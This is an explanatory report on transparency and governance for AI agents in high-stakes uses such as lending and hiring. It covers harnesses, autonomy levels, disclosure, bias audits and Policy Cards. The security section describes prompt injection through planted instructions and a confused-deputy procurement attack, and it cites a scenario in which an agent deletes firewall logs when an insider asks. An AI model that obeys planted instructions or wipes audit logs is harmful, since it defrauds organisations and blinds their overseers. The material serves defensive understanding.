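# Transparency Requirements for Autonomous AI Agents in High-Stakes Deployments

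## What transparency means for an AI agent in critical operations

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, with limited human input. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A deployment is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights, or interrupt an essential service. Examples include approving loans, running part of a hospital and managing a network. Transparency means making information about an agent available to the people who need it, in a form they can use.

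Developers were publishing documents about their AI models well before agents became common. Agents make transparency harder because they can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They argue that society needs to know who uses agents, where, why and how, which goes beyond what happens inside the software.

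### The parts of an agent

Experts have no agreed definition of an agent, but its usual parts are fairly clear. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists eight. The model does the reasoning. The instructions set the agent's role and limits, mainly through the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any task. Memory holds information from earlier steps or cases, and planning is the model's ability to break a task into steps. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by querying a database or making a payment, and protocols are the standard formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents. Controls on the agent include permissions (what it may see, use or change), automatic checks, and points at which a human must approve. The eighth part, logging and monitoring, keeps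 a record of all this.

Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, connects the agent's parts. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds the model's input text, passes on its tool calls, checks the outputs, and determines when to retry, hand over to a human or stop.

As a hypothetical example, a bank uses a lending agent for personal loans. A software vendor built the agent on a language model from a large AI developer. The system prompt contains the bank's lending policy. One tool opens application files, another queries a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments), and a third writes to the bank's loan records. The agent may decide alone on loans of up to 20,000 euros, but larger loans need a loan officer's approval. The agent's memory holds notes from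 earlier applications.

Suppose a self-employed woman applies for 12,000 euros and a loan officer releases her file to the agent. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the list of tools, some notes from memory and the text of the application. The model returns a request to query the credit bureau. The harness checks that the agent's permissions cover the query, sends it, and receives a long report, which it shortens before adding it to the model's input. The model then compares debts with income and returns a refusal with a short justification. The harness checks the format, finds the amount under the limit, and writes the refusal to the loan records before anyone at the bank has looked at the case.

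Zhang and colleagues write this loop in symbols. Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t, which consists of the text so far and anything in memory. The harness selects and arranges part of that state, c(sₜ), and the model draws an action aₜ from a probability distribution π(· | c(sₜ)). The action returns an observation oₜ, such as the bureau's report, and the harness combines sₜ, aₜ and oₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. The model receives only c(sₜ), so if the harness cut the page on which the bureau recorded that the applicant had paid off her car loan, the model made its decision without that information.

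### Why documentation of the model is not enough

The best-known document about a model is the model card, which lists the model's intended uses, test data, performance and known limitations. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, argues that such documents cover training and testing but not the rules a system must follow in a particular deployment. A model card for the lending agent's model would not cover the 20,000-euro limit, the lending policy or the shortened bureau reports.

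Measurements suggest that the harness matters a good deal. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to Zhang and colleagues, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Differences in safety can be larger. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, each with a hostile instruction hidden in material that the agent had to process. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot, although the agent completed the legitimate task more than 90% of the time in both. MiniMax M3 resisted attacks better than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but worse in Nanobot, so a bank that chose its model from a safety ranking could choose the wrong one for its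 harness.

The choice of harness affects some models more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in its best harness and 69.8% in its worst, while GLM-5.1 passed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four. None of these tests involves lending, and Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its model alone. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls that idea a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, but says the evidence against it is preliminary.

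A useful description therefore has to cover the whole combination and include a date. IMDA warns that small changes to a complex agentic system can have larger effects as they spread through it. If the vendor changed how the harness shortens bureau reports, the lending agent might start refusing different people even though the model was the same.

### Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability

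People often use these terms interchangeably. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability to "why". Chan and colleagues use explainability in a simpler sense that suits most purposes, to mean the ability to say why a system produced a particular output. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats auditability as a property of the system, which must leave enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to reconstruct and judge what happened. This evidence serves the goal of accountability by letting an auditor determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible.

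The same decision can be transparent to one observer and opaque to another. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define a behaviour Y as transparent to an observer B to the degree that B can observe the relevant information X about Y.

A system can be transparent to a regulator but not to customers, as happened with the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. In 2019 customers accused the bank of discriminating against women, after one man reported a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The bank was using a statistical model, which is much simpler than an agent. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). The bank could also name the factors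 behind each decision that people had complained about to the Department, so the decisions were explainable and the Department could audit them. But the customers had seen none of this, and the Department criticised the lack of transparency towards them.

The lending agent could have the opposite problem. Suppose the bank publishes the agent's purpose, data sources and model version, and gives each applicant a list of the steps in her case. A refused applicant would know what happened, but the refusal came from a neural network with billions of parameters, and perhaps nobody can tell which entry in the bureau's report led to it. The list would not make the agent auditable either if it recorded the agent's query to the bureau but not the response, or if bank staff could edit it afterwards without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues give a very similar example of missing information, a log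 of database calls that omits the arguments and results.

A company can be held accountable for an AI system's errors even when nobody explains how they happened. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer looking for a bereavement fare got wrong information from a chatbot on the airline's website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *It was my chatbot not me*, the airline did not try to explain how the chatbot worked or why it went wrong. The tribunal still found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay 812.02 dollars.

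That seems to contradict Nian and colleagues, who hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but they use "accountable" in a different sense. A tribunal can hold a company liable for a wrong answer without knowing which part of the software produced it. Assigning liability is harder when several companies share the work, as the bank, the vendor, the model developer and the credit bureau do. Without a record of what each contributed, the bank may pay for a fault that remains in the vendor's software.

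An agent could have all four properties and still perform badly. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much people need to learn from records depends partly on how much the agent does alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. The user is whoever issues the request, which for the lending agent is the loan officer. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

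| Level | User's role | How the work divides | The lending agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The officer works through the file and asks for a summary of the bureau's report |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent checks debts while the officer assesses income |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks how to treat irregular earnings, then drafts a decision |
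| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent decides alone and asks for approval above 20,000 euros |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent decides every application |

The bank in the example runs its agent at L4. Feng and colleagues think L4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions and L1 suits high-stakes work requiring expertise, so by their reasoning L4 is rather high for the bank. They also worry that approvers stop paying attention and approve whatever they are shown. An officer at L1 sees much of what the agent does by working with it, whereas an officer at L5 can see it only through the logs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels.

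A description of an agent needs more than its autonomy level. Autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. Autonomy is also separate from what IMDA calls the action-space, meaning what an agent's tools and permissions let it do. An agent that can overwrite loan records is a risk even at L2, while one with only a calculator could do little harm even if it ran unsupervised. The level numbers can also mislead, because scales differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of rival criteria, includes a scale on which level 3 means collaboration between human and AI, which Feng and colleagues place at L2. IMDA's own version has only four levels.

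### Who needs to know what

The five levels concern the user. The loan applicant has more at stake than the officer, and she has no place on the scale.

Operators, the people who run the agent, need the most detail. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating agents. Some wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could find faults. For end users, participants tended to favour summaries and a clear account of the system's limits, and one remarked that products very rarely come with a list of what they cannot do. The sample is small and includes only builders, so it is weak evidence about the people who use these systems or are affected by them. IMDA adds that staff who work with agents need training in the agents' common failures, such as making things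 up or getting stuck in loops.

People affected by an agent's decisions need less detail, in plain words. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the duty of transparency extends beyond the direct user to everyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions affect. IMDA recommends telling people at the point of contact that they are interacting with an agent. They should also learn what the agent may decide, how it uses their data and which human to turn to. A refused applicant will also want the reasons, but will have little use for a system prompt.

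A regulator has to see many cases at once, because discrimination can be invisible in a single file. The New York officials looked for it with a regression analysis of all the applications. An auditor is more likely to start from particular cases, and needs evidence detailed enough to check each step against the bank's policy and secure enough that the bank could not have altered it unnoticed.

The organisations that an agent deals with also need to know who they are dealing with. Before a credit bureau hands over someone's credit history, it should know that the query comes from an agent and which bank authorised it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents should have to identify themselves and the parties they act for, which they could do through agent identifiers, and that platforms should in turn have to disclose which agents they block and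 why.

The ISO standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) also matches items of information to the objectives of different stakeholders. Showing everything to everyone would expose private credit histories and make fraud checks easier to evade. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. IBM's *Lack of AI agent transparency risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, lists trade secret protection and the lack of standard requirements as likely limits on disclosure.

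### Four kinds of disclosure

These audiences need roughly four kinds of information. Governance disclosure covers who is responsible for the agent, what it is for, what it may do and who can stop it. Configuration disclosure covers the agent's settings and parts: the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory and limits. Ontology disclosure states explicitly what kinds of things the agent recognises, how they relate and which rules hold among them. Behaviour disclosure covers what the agent does in tests before deployment and in each case it handles afterwards.

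A problem in any of these areas could have caused the refusal of the 12,000-euro loan. Perhaps nobody at the bank had approved the lending policy in the prompt, or an update to the harness had cut the bureau's report too short. The agent's definition of income may exclude freelance earnings, or the model may have misread a figure that day.

This division is for convenience, and other schemes organize the material differently. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) organizes it by time, with the operating environment recording the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration at startup, then its actions, tool use and human approvals as it works.

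## How opacity leads to bias, security failures and breaches of the law

Missing information sometimes causes harm and sometimes only hides it. Suppose the lending agent refuses too many freelancers because its definition of income leaves out some of their earnings. The definition causes the refusals, but secrecy about it could let them continue for a year instead of a week. If the law entitles a refused applicant to reasons and the bank cannot find any, the missing information is itself the breach. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the right person had known in time. By that test, opacity mostly hides bias but causes many breaches of the law, and security failures include cases of both kinds.

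### How small disparities add up

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the job or the loan. Its selection-rate ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets out for employment, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the process puts the group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

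Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs and a hiring agent screens them in three steps. At each step, 80% of the remaining men pass but only 73.6% of the remaining women do, so the women's pass rate is 0.736 / 0.80 = 0.92 times the men's.

| Stage | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this step | Ratio for the process so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
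| After the completeness check | 800 | 736 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After the ranking of résumés | 640 | 542 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| After the choice of interviewees | 512 | 399 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Each step passes the four-fifths test comfortably, but the process as a whole fails it. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where each r counts only the people who reached that step. To keep R at 0.80, three equal steps need a ratio of about 0.93 each, and ten need about 0.98. Some steps, such as querying a credit bureau, remove nobody, and disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. Still, if an agent narrows the field several times before a human looks at it, each step needs a stricter threshold than 0.80.

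Anyone with the totals for the whole process would notice the 0.78. Under the US guidelines, employers start with the total, called the "bottom line", and examine the individual components if it shows adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The disparity is easier to miss when three vendors supply the three steps and each tests only its own step.

Totals can also hide differences between groups. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists for employers. The process is only partly automated and involves no agent, but it has several steps and an outside vendor. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for shortlisting in mid-salary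 jobs the ratio for women was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The results also varied by year, with the gender gap in shortlisting shrinking from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The gender figures are incomplete because 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender.

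### What experiments have found

Experiments with language models in lending, hiring and care have found biases that vary widely in size and are not always in the direction people expect. Few of these experiments involve a complete agent with working tools.

One of the largest gaps comes from mortgage lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) copied real US applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. In each copy, they changed only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority population share, to match a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. They gave the 8,373 pairs to four small open models, three of which refused the minority version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model refused 54.7% of the originals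 and 34.0% of the copies. The originals' approval rate was 0.69 times that of the copies, a measure known as the selection-rate ratio.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for the minority version, so an audit of its decisions alone would have missed the difference. The models were small, and each decision was a single call with no tools or memory. The prompt also stated the minority percentage outright. A bank could remove that figure, but only if someone at the bank knew the vendor had included it.

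Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found much less bias in *AgentFairBench*. They invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and changed only the name to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models. In 30 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, their main test detected no consistent difference between the groups. The other four were all in hiring, and in each of them the names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. The selection-rate ratio fell below 0.80 in one combination, where it was 0.774, based on only 24 invented profiles. These tests also used single calls, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an agent uses tools over many steps.

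An earlier draft of the same work mistakenly reported substantial bias. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs, and found a ratio of about 2.4. But the highest and lowest of six random draws are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random draws, so chance alone explained nearly all of the result. To catch an error like this, a regulator needs the method and the results of the repeated runs, not just a headline figure for bias.

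Bias can also enter at a step that nobody inspects. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds it in the résumé summaries that a model writes before anyone makes a decision. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) tested groups of agents on credit and income data and, according to Morla and colleagues, found bias that did not come from any single agent.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of five AI agents on 120 real emergency-care cases. The agents answered separately, debated for two rounds and then made a joint decision. The study used five models and four communication patterns, and ran each case in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In all 20 combinations, the teams on average judged the Black version of a patient to be more urgent than the white version. The gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 levels on a five-level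 urgency scale. The paper still counts it as a harm, because emergency capacity is limited and care should depend on what a patient needs.

Better records would not have revealed this bias. In a further run the agents wrote down their reasoning, and the joint decision differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 written rationales behind those decisions mentioned race. Each record looked reasonable by itself, and the difference appeared only when someone ran both versions of the same patient's case and compared the results. A hospital that never makes this comparison could therefore publish every log and still be using a biased system.

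The same experiment casts doubt on some simple remedies. Removing every mention of race from the input to the final step left the gap in place, because the agents' earlier triage levels and test orders already differed by race. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. When each of the five agents received a different version of the patient and could read the others' answers, the difference between the agents that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one shrank by 67% to 94%.

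In other studies, too, instructing models to be fair did not reliably reduce bias. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, and none reduced the disparities consistently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test, and that explicit fairness instructions did not overcome this. A bank's disclosure that its system prompt forbids discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the agent does not discriminate.

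The effects may be larger across a market than at any one company. Before language models, patterns of discrimination varied between firms, so an applicant treated unfairly by one employer could try another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that widespread use of models with similar biases would remove some of that protection. In its hiring tests, the rate of systemic exclusion, in which the same people lose out across the market, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group, and no single employer could discover this from its own records.

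### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools is largely a dispute about missing evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The tools compare résumés with job postings and are simpler than agents. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim continue, which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

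In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to sue as a class. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Claims under California law are going ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

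To belong to the age collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, contains no ages. It also says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

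These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. The similar outcomes might mean the features made little difference, but they might also reflect how little a rejected applicant can learn from a form email. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection-rate ratio by age, so neither the applicants nor Workday can use one to show whether the tools discriminate against older people. Leaving out sensitive personal data protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to detect.

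The US government has turned against this kind of claim. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of them, with final action projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable for disparate impact even without the guidelines. The experts consulted for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep testing for it.

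### How attackers exploit what nobody is watching

Many attacks on agents combine prompt injection with excess permissions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document for an agent to read and follow. The agent's user may see nothing unusual. Some companies admit that the problem may never be solved, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*.

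The agent's permissions then limit how much damage the attacker can do. If the lending agent can only read files, an injected instruction might make it produce a misleading summary. If it can also change loan records and send emails, the same instruction could make it approve a false application or send someone's credit history to a stranger.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on such risks, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a hypothetical scenario.

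| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure from the start | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old authorisations after an attacker takes over one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways that its designers did not intend, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them |
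| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents produce invented results, which other agents accept as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents together make an error over a payment, and fragmented logs obscure where it arose |

The procurement scenario is the most useful for understanding transparency. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and, through it, can use everything the agent has access to. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy",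 a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them.

The audit logs look legitimate because the agent carried out every action under its own trusted identity. They correctly show that the agent approved the payments, which it had permission to do, but an investigator would also need a record of where each request came from.

Excess permissions made the fraud possible, and the legitimate-looking logs delayed its discovery. But a lack of information had also contributed much earlier, because nobody reviewed the permissions after deployment and so nobody had reason to notice that a minor tool provided a route to the organisation's money. If someone with the authority to cut permissions had been given an up-to-date list of them, the fraud might have been prevented. The list would also help an attacker, which is a good reason to give it to security staff and auditors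 rather than publish it.

Checking actions one at a time is not enough. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) points out that harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had authority to take. The hiring agent whose three steps each pass the four-fifths test poses a similar problem. Chu also notes that a manipulated document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong on either occasion. Even with a complete log of the later task, an investigator might not find the cause.

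The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. By that standard, the bank should not let an agent decide on loans at all. Yet the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both a human's approval and agreement among several agents. They say caution is needed because security practices, testing methods and standards are still immature. The advice is probably best read as a default, so an organisation that wants to use an agent for something riskier has to show why its controls are good enough.

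### Decisions that nobody can reconstruct

Various laws require organisations to give reasons for certain decisions, keep records of them, or report serious incidents. An organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agent did may breach all these duties, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

If the woman whose 12,000-euro loan the agent refused asks why, the bank can send her the short justification the model wrote. To check whether it is accurate, the bank needs the text the model received, including the shortened version of the credit bureau's report. If the harness did not save that text, running the case again will not show whether the justification was accurate. The six agencies note that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings.

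An inaccurate reason can also do harm by leading applicants to fix the wrong thing before they reapply. US mortgage lenders record their reasons for a refusal using standard codes, such as one for too much debt relative to income. Agarwal and colleagues found that the models' codes poorly matched those that real lenders had given for the same applications. The prompts against bias widened the gap between neighbourhoods in the use of the code "Other", which gives a refused applicant very little to act on.

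Nobody can reconstruct how Barcelona Activa chose candidates for its shortlists. Galdón-Clavell's audit found that the agency's analysts kept no record of the keywords they used to search for candidates, or of why they shortlisted one person and not another. Nobody recorded which candidates the search had excluded, and the vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking methods to the agency or the auditors. If a candidate asked why she was never shortlisted, the agency could not determine whether the platform had failed to return her profile or an analyst had seen it and passed over it. No court has ruled that the agency broke the law.

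Some of the missing records in Barcelona concern human analysts' choices. An agent could improve on this because its harness can save every search term automatically, but the logs may still be hard to use. The six agencies describe them as large, often repetitive and loosely structured. They also warn that some tools may act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

In the procurement scenario, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection, so any report to the authorities would be late. The organisation would then have to work out which contracts the attacker had changed, using logs that record the attacker's approvals and the genuine ones under the same identity. This is even harder with several agents, because each one works within a narrow scope and may keep its own log. In the agencies' accountability scenario, the organisation struggles to explain the outcome,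 assign responsibility or show that it complied with the rules.

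## Disclosing who is responsible and what the agent may do

When an agent makes an error, the people investigating it or harmed by it need to know whom to ask. A governance disclosure should cover the agent's owner, purpose and limits, who approves its more serious actions, and where people can complain. For the lending agent, most of this fits on one page.

| Item | Entry for the lending agent |
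|---|---|
| Owner | The bank's head of consumer lending. The vendor maintains the software but does not set lending policy |
| Purpose | Deciding on applications for personal loans. Not for mortgages, business loans or changes to existing loans |
| Autonomy level | L4 |
| Permitted actions | Open application files that a loan officer has released; query the credit bureau about the applicant; record decisions on loans of up to 20,000 euros |
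| Forbidden actions | Change or delete earlier records; query the bureau about anyone else; alter its own limit or permissions |
| Approval point | A loan officer decides on loans above 20,000 euros. Until an officer responds, the application waits |
| Who can stop it | The duty manager in lending or IT security, by withdrawing its access to the loan records. Open applications go back to loan officers |
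| Complaints | Any applicant can ask for a new decision by a loan officer, who can overturn the agent's |
| Last review of permissions | 1 October 2026, by IT security |

The entries must be specific to be useful. The owner entry should name a post that one person holds, with the authority to change the agent or take it out of service. The stated purpose should rule out some uses, or the bank could gradually extend the agent to mortgages without anyone approving the change.

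Even a short record can reveal weak oversight. The lending agent needs an officer's approval only for large loans, which protects the bank from large losses but does not help the woman whose application for 12,000 euros the agent refused. A person will review her case only if she complains, so the bank needs to tell her how to do so when she gets the refusal.

### Inventories and agent cards

A company with many agents needs a central inventory of them and an agent card for each, which is a short document describing the agent's purpose, owner, autonomy, tools and limits. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) studied what companies want from both, using interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

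The interviewees worried about "agent sprawl". Low-code tools let employees build agents without programming, and employees at some companies had built thousands, but oversight had not kept pace. Almost all of the interviewees thought the first step had to be an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

Another worry was permission inheritance, since agents in large companies usually run with the access rights of whoever built them. One interviewee in healthcare explained that if a colleague who can see patients' health information builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can access that information too. At the bank, a fraud investigator with access to every customer's credit history might build an agent to summarise files, then share it with the marketing department.

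The interviewees therefore wanted every card to include evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has only the access its task needs. Convincing evidence might be a list that matches each permission to the task that requires it and gives the date when someone last removed unused permissions.

The agent's owner or developer would normally fill in the card. Executives would read it to learn who is responsible and how large the risk is, while security staff would use the details to restrict access. The autonomy level on the card should determine how much oversight the agent gets. (The Agent Card in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is something else. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it describes an agent's skills and security requirements to other agents, and the protocol does not cover the legal relationship between the organisations that run them.)

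In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails the same ratings. Elsayed and Jones report only the share who rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical" (40%), so the lower figure is not evidence that executives care less about oversight. The survey measured what executives want, which may differ from what works. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They designed a prototype card for a security-monitoring agent but report no test of whether it helped anyone.

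An inventory fails when employees build agents without reporting them, the problem it is supposed to solve. Elsayed and Jones suggest that governance software should generate the cards automatically, using data from the platforms where the agents run. That would keep the entries on tools and permissions up to date. But the software would miss agents on platforms it is not connected to, and it could not determine who should handle complaints.

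Cards for single agents also contain little information about how to stop several agents that work together. "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" one interviewee asked. For example, the lending agent might pass its refusals to a second agent that writes to applicants. If the duty manager stops only the lending agent, the second agent may keep sending letters based on faulty decisions. Interviewees wanted dependency graphs, which map the connections between agents and tools, partly to see what a failure would affect.

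### Policy Cards

An agent card relies on people to act on what they read. *Policy Cards* proposes a file that software can also use to check each action before the agent carries it out. Compliance specialists write the rules, and engineers must make sure the agent follows them. Auditors and regulators can read the same file and compare its numbered versions to see what changed.

Each rule has five parts: a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation, which means passing the case to a human. The lending agent's limit would take two rules. In both, the subject is the agent, the action is recording a decision and the resource is a personal loan. The effect is "allow" if the amount is at most 20,000 euros and "require escalation" if it is higher.

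The paper's fullest example is an agent that makes payments for a British bank's customers, with three rules that look roughly like this:

| Effect | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new and the amount is at most £2,000 |
| Require escalation | The risk score is 0.70 or more, or a new payee would get £1,000 or more |
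| Deny | The customer has not passed identity checks, or the payment would go to someone under sanctions |

These rules have a gap. A £5,000 payment to a familiar payee with a low risk score is too large for the first rule, but need not meet any condition in the other two. Another rule may cover this case, since the paper shows only part of the card. But none of the automatic checks it describes would find such a gap, because they detect problems such as missing fields, inconsistent dates and unknown effects. A careful author would add a final rule that escalates everything the others do not cover.

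A Policy Card can also contain temporary exceptions. In another example, the card for an agent that helps judge how urgently patients need care allows remote clinics a 12-hour exception to its rules if two people approve it. The same card forbids the agent to issue a diagnosis or prescription. Some events, such as a payment without an identity check, trigger an immediate review.

The format suits rules with conditions that software can measure. The bank can use it to set a limit of 20,000 euros, but not to forbid unreasonable refusals unless someone first decides how to measure them. None of the card's ten sections covers complaints, although the bank could add a duty to tell applicants how to complain. Complaints also affect how long the bank should keep records. The payments card requires it to keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence might be gone by the time a customer complains after four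 months.

### Whether anyone enforces the rules

A bank could publish a good Policy Card and still run an agent that ignores it. *Policy Cards* addresses this with a cycle called Declare-Do-Audit. Before deployment, the bank checks the card automatically and stores its version number with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. While the agent runs, software applies the rules to each action and logs which rule it used, what the conditions were and what happened. Afterwards, auditors replay the logged events and compare them with the card.

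The bank can also run stress tests by sending invented cases to a test system that uses the same card as the live agent. For the lending agent, testers might submit one application for 19,999 euros and another for 20,001, and check that only the second reaches a loan officer. They should also try two applications for 12,000 euros each from the same person on the same day. The agent could approve both under the rules as written, although they total 24,000 euros. In that case the test would have revealed a bad rule, even though the enforcement worked correctly.

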